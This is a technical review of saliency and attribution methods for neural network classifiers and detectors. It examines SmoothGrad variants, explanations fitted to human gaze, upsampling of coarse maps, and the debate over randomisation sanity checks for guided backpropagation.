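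When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced by the average colour, the original ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while retrained networks classified 63.5% correctly. Accuracy on intact pictures was 76.7%. The experiments covered 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, with five networks trained for each level of damage.

Removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad was still worse than random and often worse than a single unsmoothed map, although it takes 15 times as much computation. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, both did far better than random on all three datasets.

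The contrast comes from how the methods treat fluctuations in the gradient. Suppose the gradient at pixel A is +3, −3, +3 and −3 in four noisy copies of the image, and at pixel B it is +1 in all four.

| Pixel | SmoothGrad (average) | SmoothGrad-Squared (average of squares) | VarGrad (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad assigns A a score of zero, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rank it first. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so these two methods give similar scores when the average is small, which Hooker and colleagues found to be common. On this benchmark, therefore, the useful part was the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages out to make the map cleaner.

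That is the strongest evidence in this case that choosing by eye did harm, but it has several weaknesses. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 copies and attributed this number to the SmoothGrad paper, which had recommended about 50. The random error in the average is about 1.8 times as large with 15 copies as with 50. They also found that squaring a single gradient map, without averaging, moved it from below random to slightly above. Squaring cannot change how numbers rank by absolute size, so they had probably ranked the unsquared scores by signed value, or else combined the colour channels differently. Smilkov and colleagues used absolute values for ImageNet. The version of SmoothGrad that did worse than random guessing may therefore not be the one whose maps people had admired.

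The benchmark is also open to question because the retrained networks are new models, which may learn from features that the original ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that they can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, as the random removals show, so any method that marks solid regions may score well.

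SmoothGrad-Squared also shows how easily users can overlook a setting. Smilkov and colleagues did not describe it in their SmoothGrad paper, but Hooker and colleagues report that it was the default in the code released with that method. People who ran the code with this default and cited the paper were therefore citing a different formula from the one they used. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* gives the name SmoothGrad-Squared to a third formula, which squares the average instead of averaging the squares. In the example, this formula gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. Its scores always rank in the same order as the absolute values of ordinary SmoothGrad scores.

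### A rule for the noise level

In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) explain why different noise levels can give conflicting maps. They break the model's output into waves, whose frequency is how quickly the output rises and falls as a pixel gets brighter. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency ω, which amplifies high frequencies relative to low ones. Averaging over noise of level σ multiplies it by exp(−2π²σ²ω²), which suppresses high frequencies. Together they let through a band of frequencies centred on 1/(2πσ), so 10% noise favours waves of about 1.6 cycles over the full brightness range and 20% noise favours about 0.8. Changing the noise level therefore changes which part of the model's behaviour the map shows.

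They warn that people are tempted to look for settings that make an explanation show what they think it should. They propose instead choosing the noise level that best matches the frequencies in the classifier, whether or not a person finds the result sensible. Such a rule would remove the temptation, since people can apply it without seeing a map.

However, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive the rule for SmoothGrad-Squared, where their mathematics looks doubtful. They give the squared version a similar filter, in which more noise suppresses fast ripples. But for f(x) = x + 0.02 sin(100x), the average squared gradient is 3 for any noise level of 0.05 or more, and the ripple accounts for 2 of the 3. Extra noise does not remove the ripple's contribution because squaring stops the positive and negative slopes from cancelling. Support for their approach therefore has to come more from their experiments,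 which tested it by removing pixels.

### Enlarging a coarse map

Occlusion, Meaningful Perturbation and Grad-CAM all produce small maps that the analyst has to enlarge. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a network's last convolutional layer, often a 7 by 7 grid. Most software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values into a smooth slope. If a cell with a score of 10 lies beside a cell with a score of 0, pixels in the second cell get scores of up to 5 near the border.

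Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate* that interpolation methods suit photographs but distort explanations. Bilinear enlargement leaks scores across the edges of objects. Bicubic enlargement, which uses some negative weights, can also create false bright areas. In one demonstration, a square, a triangle and a circle had different correct explanations but identical enlarged maps. Interpolation can hardly be the only cause, because no method can distinguish shapes with identical coarse grids without further information.

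Their own method brings in such information. It divides the picture into segments, gives each segment a score s for its importance to the model, and shares out the total M of each coarse cell among the pixels inside it:

score of a pixel = M · exp(s/ε) / Σ exp(s/ε),

where the sum runs over the pixels in the cell. The total for each cell stays the same, and pixels in more important segments get more of it. Buono and colleagues prove that, given four properties they consider desirable and the assumption that shares do not depend on M, this is the only possible formula, up to the choice of ε.

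The choice of ε can greatly change how a cell's score is divided. If half of a cell is object, with s = 0.9, and half is background, with s = 0.5, the object gets 98% of the cell's score when ε = 0.1 and 60% when ε = 1. The proof does not determine ε, much as completeness does not determine the baseline in Integrated Gradients. The analyst must also choose how to segment the picture and score the segments.

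On artificial shapes with a known answer, the overlap between the map and the correct region rose from 0.79 with bilinear enlargement to 0.86 with the method of Buono and colleagues. With perfect segment scores it reached 0.96, so the quality of those scores limits the method. On ordinary classifiers, their method's infidelity, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input, was between about 6 and 12,000 times lower than with bilinear enlargement. They explain that infidelity squares errors in the totals, which their method preserves by design and interpolation does not, so a value thousands of times lower does not mean the maps are thousands of times more accurate.

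Small differences in enlargement can affect a comparison of methods. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) replaced bilinear enlargement with a linear version and found that the effect it was measuring halved. All the methods in the comparison then appeared to distinguish less well than the simple gradient. The paper recommends the bilinear version.

Buono and colleagues also offer a variant that moves scores between cells, towards the segments that seem important to the model's output. They recommend it when the coarse map has a "background bias". On the two datasets where they saw this bias, the variant lowered infidelity in four of six comparisons with their main method, but on ImageNet it raised infidelity in all three. Background scores may be an error in the coarse map, or they may mark something the model does use, like the watermark, so an analyst should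 check with edits like those in the horse study before moving them.

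## Explanations fitted to human attention

Human expectations influence smoothing and enlargement informally, through researchers' taste in maps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, made agreement with people the stated objective. They used records of where people looked while doing much the same task as a model, and an algorithm found the settings that brought the attribution map closest to those records. Because they also measured faithfulness, their results show some of what was lost by choosing settings this way.

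### Eight numbers and an eye tracker

The method builds on Grad-CAM. Each filter in a network's last convolutional layer produces an activation map Aᵏ, a coarse grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over the grid to get one weight per filter. It then adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative values to zero.

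That averaging causes trouble for an object detector, a model that draws a labelled box around each object it finds, because it discards the gradient's information about where each object is. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the gradient at every position, in a variant they call FullGrad-CAM:

S = ReLU(Σₖ ∂y/∂Aᵏ ⊙ Aᵏ),

where ⊙ multiplies two grids position by position. Their Human Attention-Guided method, HAG-XAI, adds adjustable parts to this formula:

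S = G₂ ∗ ReLU(Σₖ (G₁ ∗ φ(∂y/∂Aᵏ)) ⊙ ψ(Aᵏ)).

G₁ and G₂ are Gaussian blurs, one for the gradients and one for the finished map. The functions φ and ψ rescale positive and negative values separately, as in

φ(θ) = a⁺·max(θ, 0) + a⁻·min(θ, 0).

When a⁺ = 1, φ discards negative gradients if a⁻ = 0 and takes absolute values if a⁻ = −1. Smilkov and colleagues chose absolute values for SmoothGrad by looking at maps. Each blur has a height and a width, and each rescaling has two slopes, which makes eight numbers to train. The network's weights stay fixed.

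Training minimises the mean squared difference between the attribution map and the human attention map, plus 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two maps. This objective doesn't reward faithfulness. But the same eight numbers apply to every picture, so the method can't copy the human map and must build its own from the network's signals.

For detectors, the method makes a separate map for each object, divides each map by its total, and then adds the maps up, so a distant car counts as much as a nearby lorry. Liu and colleagues did this because people searching a scene tend to look more at small objects, a reason that may not apply to the detector.

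The human data came from two experiments. For classification, participants in an earlier study viewed ImageNet pictures while an eye tracker recorded where their gaze rested. In one task they named the object aloud as quickly as possible, and in the other they typed an explanation of why the picture belonged to its class, as if to a young child. For detection, participants searched driving scenes for cars, trucks and buses, pressed the spacebar when they thought they had found them all, and then clicked where they remembered seeing them. Forty-nine people saw one set of 160 scenes and 27 saw another. In both experiments, the researchers blurred the recorded gaze points by about one degree of visual angle to make a map.

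These maps show where people looked, which can differ from what they used. Someone can see a road or a stable in their peripheral vision.

### Classification: more trust, less faithfulness

The classification test used 144 pictures from 18 classes, such as ants, harps and umbrellas, and two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, which classified about 91% and 89% of the pictures correctly. Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness by how far the model's score fell under deletion and rose under insertion. Higher is therefore better on both measures, whereas lower is better on most deletion scores.

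Before any fitting, the researchers scored the human attention maps for faithfulness, as if they were explanations of the classifiers. The human maps were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps, which suggests that the classifiers relied partly on features that people did not look at. Maps from the explaining task were more faithful than maps from the naming task. People who name an object quickly may look only at as much as they need, while people who explain look more widely. The choice of human task is therefore also a setting, because the two tasks give different targets for fitting.

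As these scores suggested, fitting raised the correlation with human attention for both image classifiers and both tasks, to more than 0.7 with the explaining data. Faithfulness fell slightly in most comparisons, and only Xception's insertion score improved. The journal version, *Human attention guided explainable artificial intelligence for computer vision models* (2024), adds that users trusted the fitted explanations more.

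The rise in plausibility is expected because the algorithm optimised for it, although Liu and colleagues did measure it on images not used in the fitting. The fall in faithfulness is more informative because nothing in the training objective favoured it.

### Detection: both scores rise

Liu and colleagues explained two detectors trained on driving scenes, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN, each of which found about three quarters of the objects. Here the comparison before fitting had the opposite result. On insertion, human attention maps were in most cases more faithful than maps from existing methods, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. On deletion, the human maps were also more faithful for Yolo-v5s, but FullGrad-CAM was more faithful for Faster-RCNN.

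They fitted the eight numbers on the first set of scenes and tested them on the second, which different people had viewed. The correlation with human attention exceeded 0.7 on the second set, and the journal version reports that plausibility, faithfulness and user trust all rose. An ablation study, which switches parts of the method on and off, shows which ones produced the gains.

| Detector | Fitted parts | Correlation with human attention | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
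|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s | None | 0.355 | 0.448 | 0.010 |
| Yolo-v5s | Blurs only | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.081 |
| Yolo-v5s | All | 0.691 | 0.566 | 0.084 |
| Faster-RCNN | None | 0.535 | 0.776 | 0.056 |
| Faster-RCNN | Blurs only | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.132 |
| Faster-RCNN | All | 0.720 | 0.670 | 0.129 |

For Yolo-v5s, the blurs alone gave about 95% of the gain in faithfulness on each test. For Faster-RCNN, the blurs more than doubled the insertion score. Adding the other parts then made the map more human-like (0.640 to 0.720), with almost no effect on faithfulness.

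The deletion score for Faster-RCNN fell by 14%, which doesn't fit the claim that faithfulness improved. Liu and colleagues set this result aside because the untuned maps for that detector are fragmented, and deleting many scattered fragments can disrupt a network more than the lost information would. The objection is reasonable, but they raised it about a result that didn't support their claim while keeping deletion as evidence for Yolo-v5s. The evidence that faithfulness improved for Faster-RCNN therefore rests on insertion, which has the opposite bias and favours solid regions, such as those a blur produces.

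Liu and colleagues also applied the fitted numbers, without any further eye tracking, to a detector trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. Over 5,000 pictures, the fitted method scored 0.756 on deletion and 0.133 on insertion, compared with 0.741 and 0.109 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.521 and 0.004 for FullGrad-CAM. The improvement over Grad-CAM, the best older method, was modest, and much smaller than the improvement over FullGrad-CAM, the variant that the fitting started from.

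### Why the same tuning helps one model and hurts another

Fitting an attribution method to human attention moves its map towards the human map. Whether this makes the map more faithful depends on which map, the original or the human one, was closer to what the model relied on.

Suppose a classifier takes 60% of its evidence from the object, Grad-CAM puts 65% of its scores there, and people direct 90% of their attention there. Moving the map halfway towards human attention raises its share on the object to 77.5%, so the error grows from 5 percentage points to 17.5. Now suppose a detector takes 80% of its evidence from the vehicles, a noisy attribution method puts 40% of its scores there, and people again direct 90% of their attention there. Moving this map halfway raises its share on the vehicles to 65%, so the error shrinks from 40 points to 15.

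In the second case, the human map only has to be less wrong than the map it replaces. Liu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that detectors and people use similar information and that existing methods fail to capture it, but their own results give some reason to doubt this.

The fitted values look largely like repairs to technical faults. For Yolo-v5s, the raw gradient covered very small areas, and training produced a wide blur for the gradient and hardly any for the finished map. For Faster-RCNN, a pooling step had left a grid pattern in the map, and training produced a wide blur for the finished map and none for the gradient. An engineer might have made both repairs without eye-tracking data. A good control would be a plain blur whose width is set by a faithfulness test on separate pictures. If this blur did as well as the fitted ones, the human data would have been a convenient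 way to find the right amount of smoothing, but not evidence about how detectors process images.

If human-like maps were faithful because detectors use what people use, more human-like maps should tend to be more faithful. Across individual pictures, the correlations between human-likeness and faithfulness were 0.18 and 0.09 for insertion and −0.03 and −0.04 for deletion. The largest accounts for about 3% of the variation. These figures describe the untuned maps, whose faults may have hidden a stronger relationship, but the fitted maps show a similar mismatch. For Yolo-v5s, their correlation with human attention was 0.69 whether or not another object partly hid a vehicle, while the insertion score was 0.099 for scenes with a partly hidden vehicle and 0.037 for the rest.

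*Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (2023), a shorter conference paper, reports that FullGrad-CAM was more faithful to Yolo-v5s than human attention was when the test deleted only a small part of the picture. The human attention maps became more faithful than FullGrad-CAM only as the deleted area grew. This would be expected if the detector depended most on a few specific spots and people's gaze covered the vehicle more broadly.

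The faithfulness test can't settle the question, partly because of its stopping rule. For detectors, it stops once the deleted or inserted area equals the combined area of all the boxes the detector drew. If the vehicles fill 5% of a scene, the test covers only the 5% of pixels that the map ranks highest. If a map filled in the boxes, those pixels would all be on vehicles and the map would probably score well, without showing whether the detector used the wheels, the headlights or the outline, or whether it also used the road. The result does show that the regions people look at matter to the detector, but that is a fairly weak form of similarity when the task is to find vehicles.

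Testing the stronger claim would require editing the pictures. Researchers could cover the wheels in some and the lights in others, then check whether the detector's drops in performance match those of people searching the same pictures. They should also try the fitted settings on a detector that relies on something people ignore, because settings chosen on a sound model may not reveal the fault in an unsound one, as with the LRP rules that scored well on localisation.

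### A search that rewards both

Some newer tools combine plausibility and faithfulness in a single objective. One of them, *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025), searches over eleven attribution methods and their settings. Kriš and colleagues tested it on models that match social media posts to previously fact-checked claims. Five annotators marked the words that justified each match, yielding 512 usable pairs of post and claim.

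The program scores each candidate as

w_P × plausibility + w_F × faithfulness,

where plausibility is the agreement between the highlighted words and the annotators' words, and faithfulness comes from tests that remove words. Users can set the two weights, and the example configuration makes each 0.5. The objective therefore gives explicit credit for matching what people marked, whether or not the model used those words.

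| Method, most faithful first | Combined score at equal weights | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.797 | 0.627 | 0.967 |
| Plain gradient | 0.794 | 0.621 | 0.966 |
| Occlusion | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.963 |
| LIME | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.962 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.730 | 0.516 | 0.943 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.641 | 0.354 | 0.927 |

Plausibility largely decided the ranking, even though both criteria had a weight of 0.5, because plausibility varied by 0.32 across all eleven methods and faithfulness by only 0.04. Gradient SHAP, a relative of expected gradients, would have come first on faithfulness alone, and occlusion third. Gradient SHAP would win on the combined score only if the weight on plausibility dropped below about 8%. A user who chose equal weights to be even-handed would probably not expect plausibility to have so much more influence.

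In this study, choosing occlusion over Gradient SHAP reduced faithfulness by only 0.004. Kriš and colleagues write that plausibility and faithfulness often conflict, but in their results the more plausible methods were mostly the more faithful ones too, with a rank correlation of about 0.87 across the eleven methods. They call conservative LRP technically valid but potentially confusing, yet it came last on both measures. Using the same objective would be dangerous with a model that matches posts for a bad reason, such as a shared name or hashtag. The annotators would not have marked those words, so the search would lower the score of any setting that revealed them.

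The winning setting for occlusion hid five tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Hiding that many together spreads credit over neighbouring words, and people tend to mark phrases, which may partly explain the setting's lead in plausibility. Similarly, blurring an attribution map of a driving scene makes it look more like a record of someone's gaze.

### What readability costs

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more directly in *Comparables XAI*, for explanations that use examples instead of attribution maps. To explain a model's estimate for a house, their system starts from a similar house with a known price and changes it step by step into the house being valued. In one case it started from a $600,000 house, subtracted $76,800 for a smaller living area, added $2,800 for better condition and $44,800 for a location slightly nearer the centre, and arrived at about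 $571,000.

The system chooses the steps by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties. The faithfulness penalty is the gap between the explanation's estimate and the model's prediction. The other four, meant to improve readability, favour few changes per step, only one change to each attribute, no reversals of direction, and steps of similar size. Because the explanation produces its own price, Zhang and colleagues could measure unfaithfulness in dollars, without deleting anything from the input.

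They fixed the weight on faithfulness at 1 and raised the other weights one at a time, and raising any of them made the explanation less faithful. They set the weights on making few changes and on changing each attribute only once to 10, roughly where the benefit levelled off or faithfulness began to fall steeply, and set the other two weights to 1. Moderate weights often made the explanation much easier to read with only a small loss of faithfulness. But a heavier penalty on reversals seems to have had little benefit, since it hardly changed the number of reversals and still made the explanation less faithful.

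This is a better way to make the compromise than judging finished explanations by eye, because a reader can see what each step towards readability loses and disagree with the choice. But like completeness in Integrated Gradients, the measure constrains the total without determining how to divide it among the attributes.

### Whether users notice

Zhang and colleagues then asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries with one of four versions of the explanation. Those who had the most faithful version, with step-by-step adjustments, made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other participants. But ratings of helpfulness and ease of use did not differ significantly between versions.

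Each participant saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. They were also estimating the true price or salary, not judging how the model worked, and the most faithful version was also the closest to the true values. A smaller study of 25 people gives some idea of how users judge explanations. One participant objected to a version that gave education a large weight in a salary, arguing that no employer would care about a degree after 25 years of work. The weight may well have been spurious, since it came from a regression on a few examples. But the participant's objection was about employers, and would have been the same if the model really had relied on education.

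Similar doubts apply to trust in attribution maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, notes earlier findings that such maps often raised people's reported trust in an AI system without improving how well people and AI performed together. With HAG-XAI, users trusted the fitted maps for classification more, even though those maps were slightly less faithful. The difference may have been too small for users to notice. A direct test would be to show people two maps of a model known to rely on a watermark, one marking the watermark and the other fitted to human gaze, and ask which one describes the model.

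## Guided backpropagation and tests with a known answer

People find the maps from guided backpropagation convincing, even though the method isn't fitted to human gaze. It makes one change to the ordinary gradient, which replaces the speckle with crisp outlines. On ImageNet it marked objects almost as well as the best LRP composite. Researchers have argued for years about how much its maps depend on the network, and this debate led to a test that developers now apply to many other methods.

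### What the method discards

To compute a gradient map, a program starts from the class score and works back to the pixels. At each ReLU neuron it needs a rule for what to pass on. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compares three rules. Let y be the neuron's weighted sum when the network classified the picture, and R the gradient that arrives from the layer above. The ordinary gradient passes R on only if y is positive, because otherwise the neuron was off and a tiny change to its inputs would have had no effect. DeconvNet, an earlier visualisation method, passes R on only if R itself is positive. Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both y and R are positive.

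| Neuron's sum y | Arriving gradient R | Ordinary gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the neuron was active and counted against the class. Guided backpropagation deletes this kind of evidence in every layer.

Guided backpropagation appealed to people largely because of how its maps looked. Nie and colleagues write that methods of this kind attracted a lot of attention, but that little work had examined how they relate to the network's decisions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) say there is "no clear sense" in which the better-looking maps are better. Neither remark establishes why the inventors of guided backpropagation chose its rule.

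### Rebuilding the picture

Nie and colleagues found a mathematical reason for the crisp outlines. They began with an untrained network that had one layer of small random filters, a ReLU and an output layer with random weights. Each filter covers one patch of the picture at a time, and it responds when the filter and the patch, treated as vectors, point in roughly the same direction. The map at that patch is a weighted sum of the filters that responded.

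With the ordinary gradient, the weights are positive or negative at random, so the filters tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive weights. These filters differ in most ways, but each points partly in the direction of the patch, so their sum does too.

For example, take a patch that points along the first axis and four filters that responded to it: (1, 2), (1, −2), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the first two have an output weight of +1 and the other two −1. The ordinary gradient adds them with their signs and gets (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps the first two and gets (2, 0), which is the direction of the patch. Another class would have different weights, but with enough filters any positively weighted half would give nearly the same direction. The result is roughly a copy of the input picture, whichever class the analyst asks about.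 (It is only rough, partly because the sum preserves a patch's pattern but not its overall strength.)

The recovery depends on small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When they connected every hidden neuron to every pixel instead, 70,000 neurons gave a worse copy than 64 small filters did.

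A trained network is not random, so the theory applies only partly. In VGG-16, the trained convolutional layers filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns, and guided backpropagation reconstructs what is left. This filtering is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the guided maps differed much less than the gradient maps. They also made changes to a photograph of a panda that a person could not see but that led VGG-16 to label it "busby", a tall fur hat. These changes altered the gradient map a great deal but barely affected the guided map.

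The guided map reflected some of the training. When Nie and colleagues randomised the dense layers but kept the trained convolutional layers below them, the map barely changed. When they randomised the whole network, the background reappeared in fine detail. So the map can show which patches get through the convolutional layers, but very little of how the dense layers use those patches to choose a label such as "panda" or "busby".

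### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of check into a general test. The tester computes a map for a trained network, replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and computes the map again for the same picture. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. If the map stays the same throughout, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

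Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and the results were similar. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways: rank correlation of the signed scores, rank correlation of the absolute values, SSIM, and the correlation between edge directions. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 pictures to random noise, and all four gave values near zero.

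The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided map by a Grad-CAM map. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays. Its guided map was practically indistinguishable from the one they got after randomizing all the network's weights. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on the network.

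For Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depended on the similarity measure. A viewer could still make out the bird in the maps after several blocks had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost at once.

Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Suppose four pixels have brightness 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the trained network's gradients are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The scores are then 1, −0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. If randomisation changes the gradients to −1, −1, +1 and +1, the scores become −1, −0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.2, but it is 1 for their absolute values, which are identical. In this example, a map of absolute values shows only the brightness of the picture, which does not depend on the network.

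Grad-CAM passed, but it might have failed if the testers had used only SSIM. By that measure, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Perhaps this is because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, and such maps often resemble each other.

### When the right map resembles a random network's

Yona and Greenfeld object that a map can stay the same for a good reason. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network will also respond to it. Two similar maps would then both be right. Many ImageNet pictures pose the same problem because they show a single object in the middle.

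They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the tester uses, so the effect of the weights gets mixed up with the effect of the task. Their remedy is to average over tasks t that could have produced the same picture x:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x),

where S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. A method is insensitive to the model only if the maps stay the same across tasks, including tasks where the trained network should ignore the most obvious object.

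They built several such tasks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso's class determined the label.

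Guided backpropagation passed each test. Its maps for the trained networks differed clearly from those for random ones, and in the tasks with two objects, the maps marked the object that determined the label. For the espresso and baboon, the map for a network with no training on the task marked both photographs, while the trained network's map marked only the espresso.

These results are less decisive than they look. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, which is more defensible when the answer is known but doesn't show how often the method succeeds. The network for the paired photographs was right only about 77% of the time, so it may sometimes have relied on the wrong photograph.

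The results also fit the theory of Nie and colleagues. Training on the paired photographs could teach the convolutional layers to suppress baboons, and a partial reconstruction would then leave the baboon out. One could test whether the map explains a particular class by placing an espresso next to a banana, training the network to recognise both, and computing a map for each. The picture of a cat and a dog was used this way to test the LRP rules.

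*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the same method can perform very differently on the test when the network and task change. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, it confirmed that the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

### Why noise passes and faithful maps may not

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did much worse than the gradient methods in the randomisation test, but much better when they hid parts of the picture. In this second test, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the class probability fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks,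 guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

Both results can be right. A reconstruction of the prominent parts of a picture will often mark the object, so it can score well on a deletion test even if the map looks the same for every class, as it did with LRP's α = 1, β = 0 rule.

Binder and colleagues have a different explanation, which begins with noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

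(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. The factor falls towards zero whenever the covariance does, whatever the reason. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.6. If each map also contained unrelated noise with three times the variance of the rest, the correlation would be 0.15. The noisier method would look much more sensitive to the weights, although the noise explains nothing. Fresh random numbers would get close to the best possible result. Gradients of deep networks behave much like noise, so the test favours them.

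The other part of their explanation is that randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers stay trained while the upper ones are randomised. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the trained layers and g for the random ones. If the output of φ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output of the whole network, whatever g does, and a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, LRP maps still gave little relevance to a lake surface or a stretch of grass.

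Strong activations tend to keep their influence too. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size. Under random weights, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, much of the signal bypassed it through these connections, so the scores for the thousand classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. The attribution map changed little because the network still computed much the same function.

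These arguments justify some similarity in the early steps of the test. They do not cover the last step, when the whole network is random. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided maps survived that step too, which the reconstruction theory explains better. LRP also did badly under randomisation, so Binder and its other inventors had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check the mathematics.

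Binder and colleagues recommend keeping the test to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not using it to rank the methods that pass. This limit is sensible because a method can improve its rank just by adding noise.

Developers can also design a method to pass a particular test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two methods, gradient times input and LRP, by comparing the scores of every class at each pixel and setting irrelevant pixels to zero. The modified methods pass the checks, and according to the paper, their maps remain useful to human viewers. Comparing classes is a reasonable way to make an explanation more specific, but passing a test is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was designed to pass it.

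### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these faults. Their first new version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, before measuring similarity. The gradient methods then did worse, as expected from the argument about noise, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. On these figures, the noise that averaging can remove accounts for a small part of the gap.

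Their second version randomises the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase, (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained. The reasoning is that a random network makes less orderly predictions, so a faithful map should become less orderly too. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found.

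That reversal deserves some caution, because the entropy of a histogram doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image. If every high score moved from the horse to the watermark, the entropy would stay the same. In some experiments, maps of random numbers also ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the epsilon rule.

Hedström and colleagues then rated the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give steady results under slight disturbances of the picture or the network, and different results under severe ones. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons. But all the ratings lay between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were small compared with their spread.

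The randomisation test therefore has as many settings as the methods it judges.

| Setting of the test | Choices | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the scores | Signed or absolute | Integrated Gradients loses its similarity at once, or keeps much of it |
| Order of randomisation | From the output down, or from the pixels up | From the pixels up, maps change faster and the gaps between methods narrow |
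| Noisy copies | 1 or 50 | Gradient methods look less sensitive with 50 |
| Measure | SSIM or increase in entropy | Guided backpropagation ranks below or above the gradient |
| Normalisation | By the largest score or by the root mean square | One extreme pixel can rescale the whole map, or hardly affects it |

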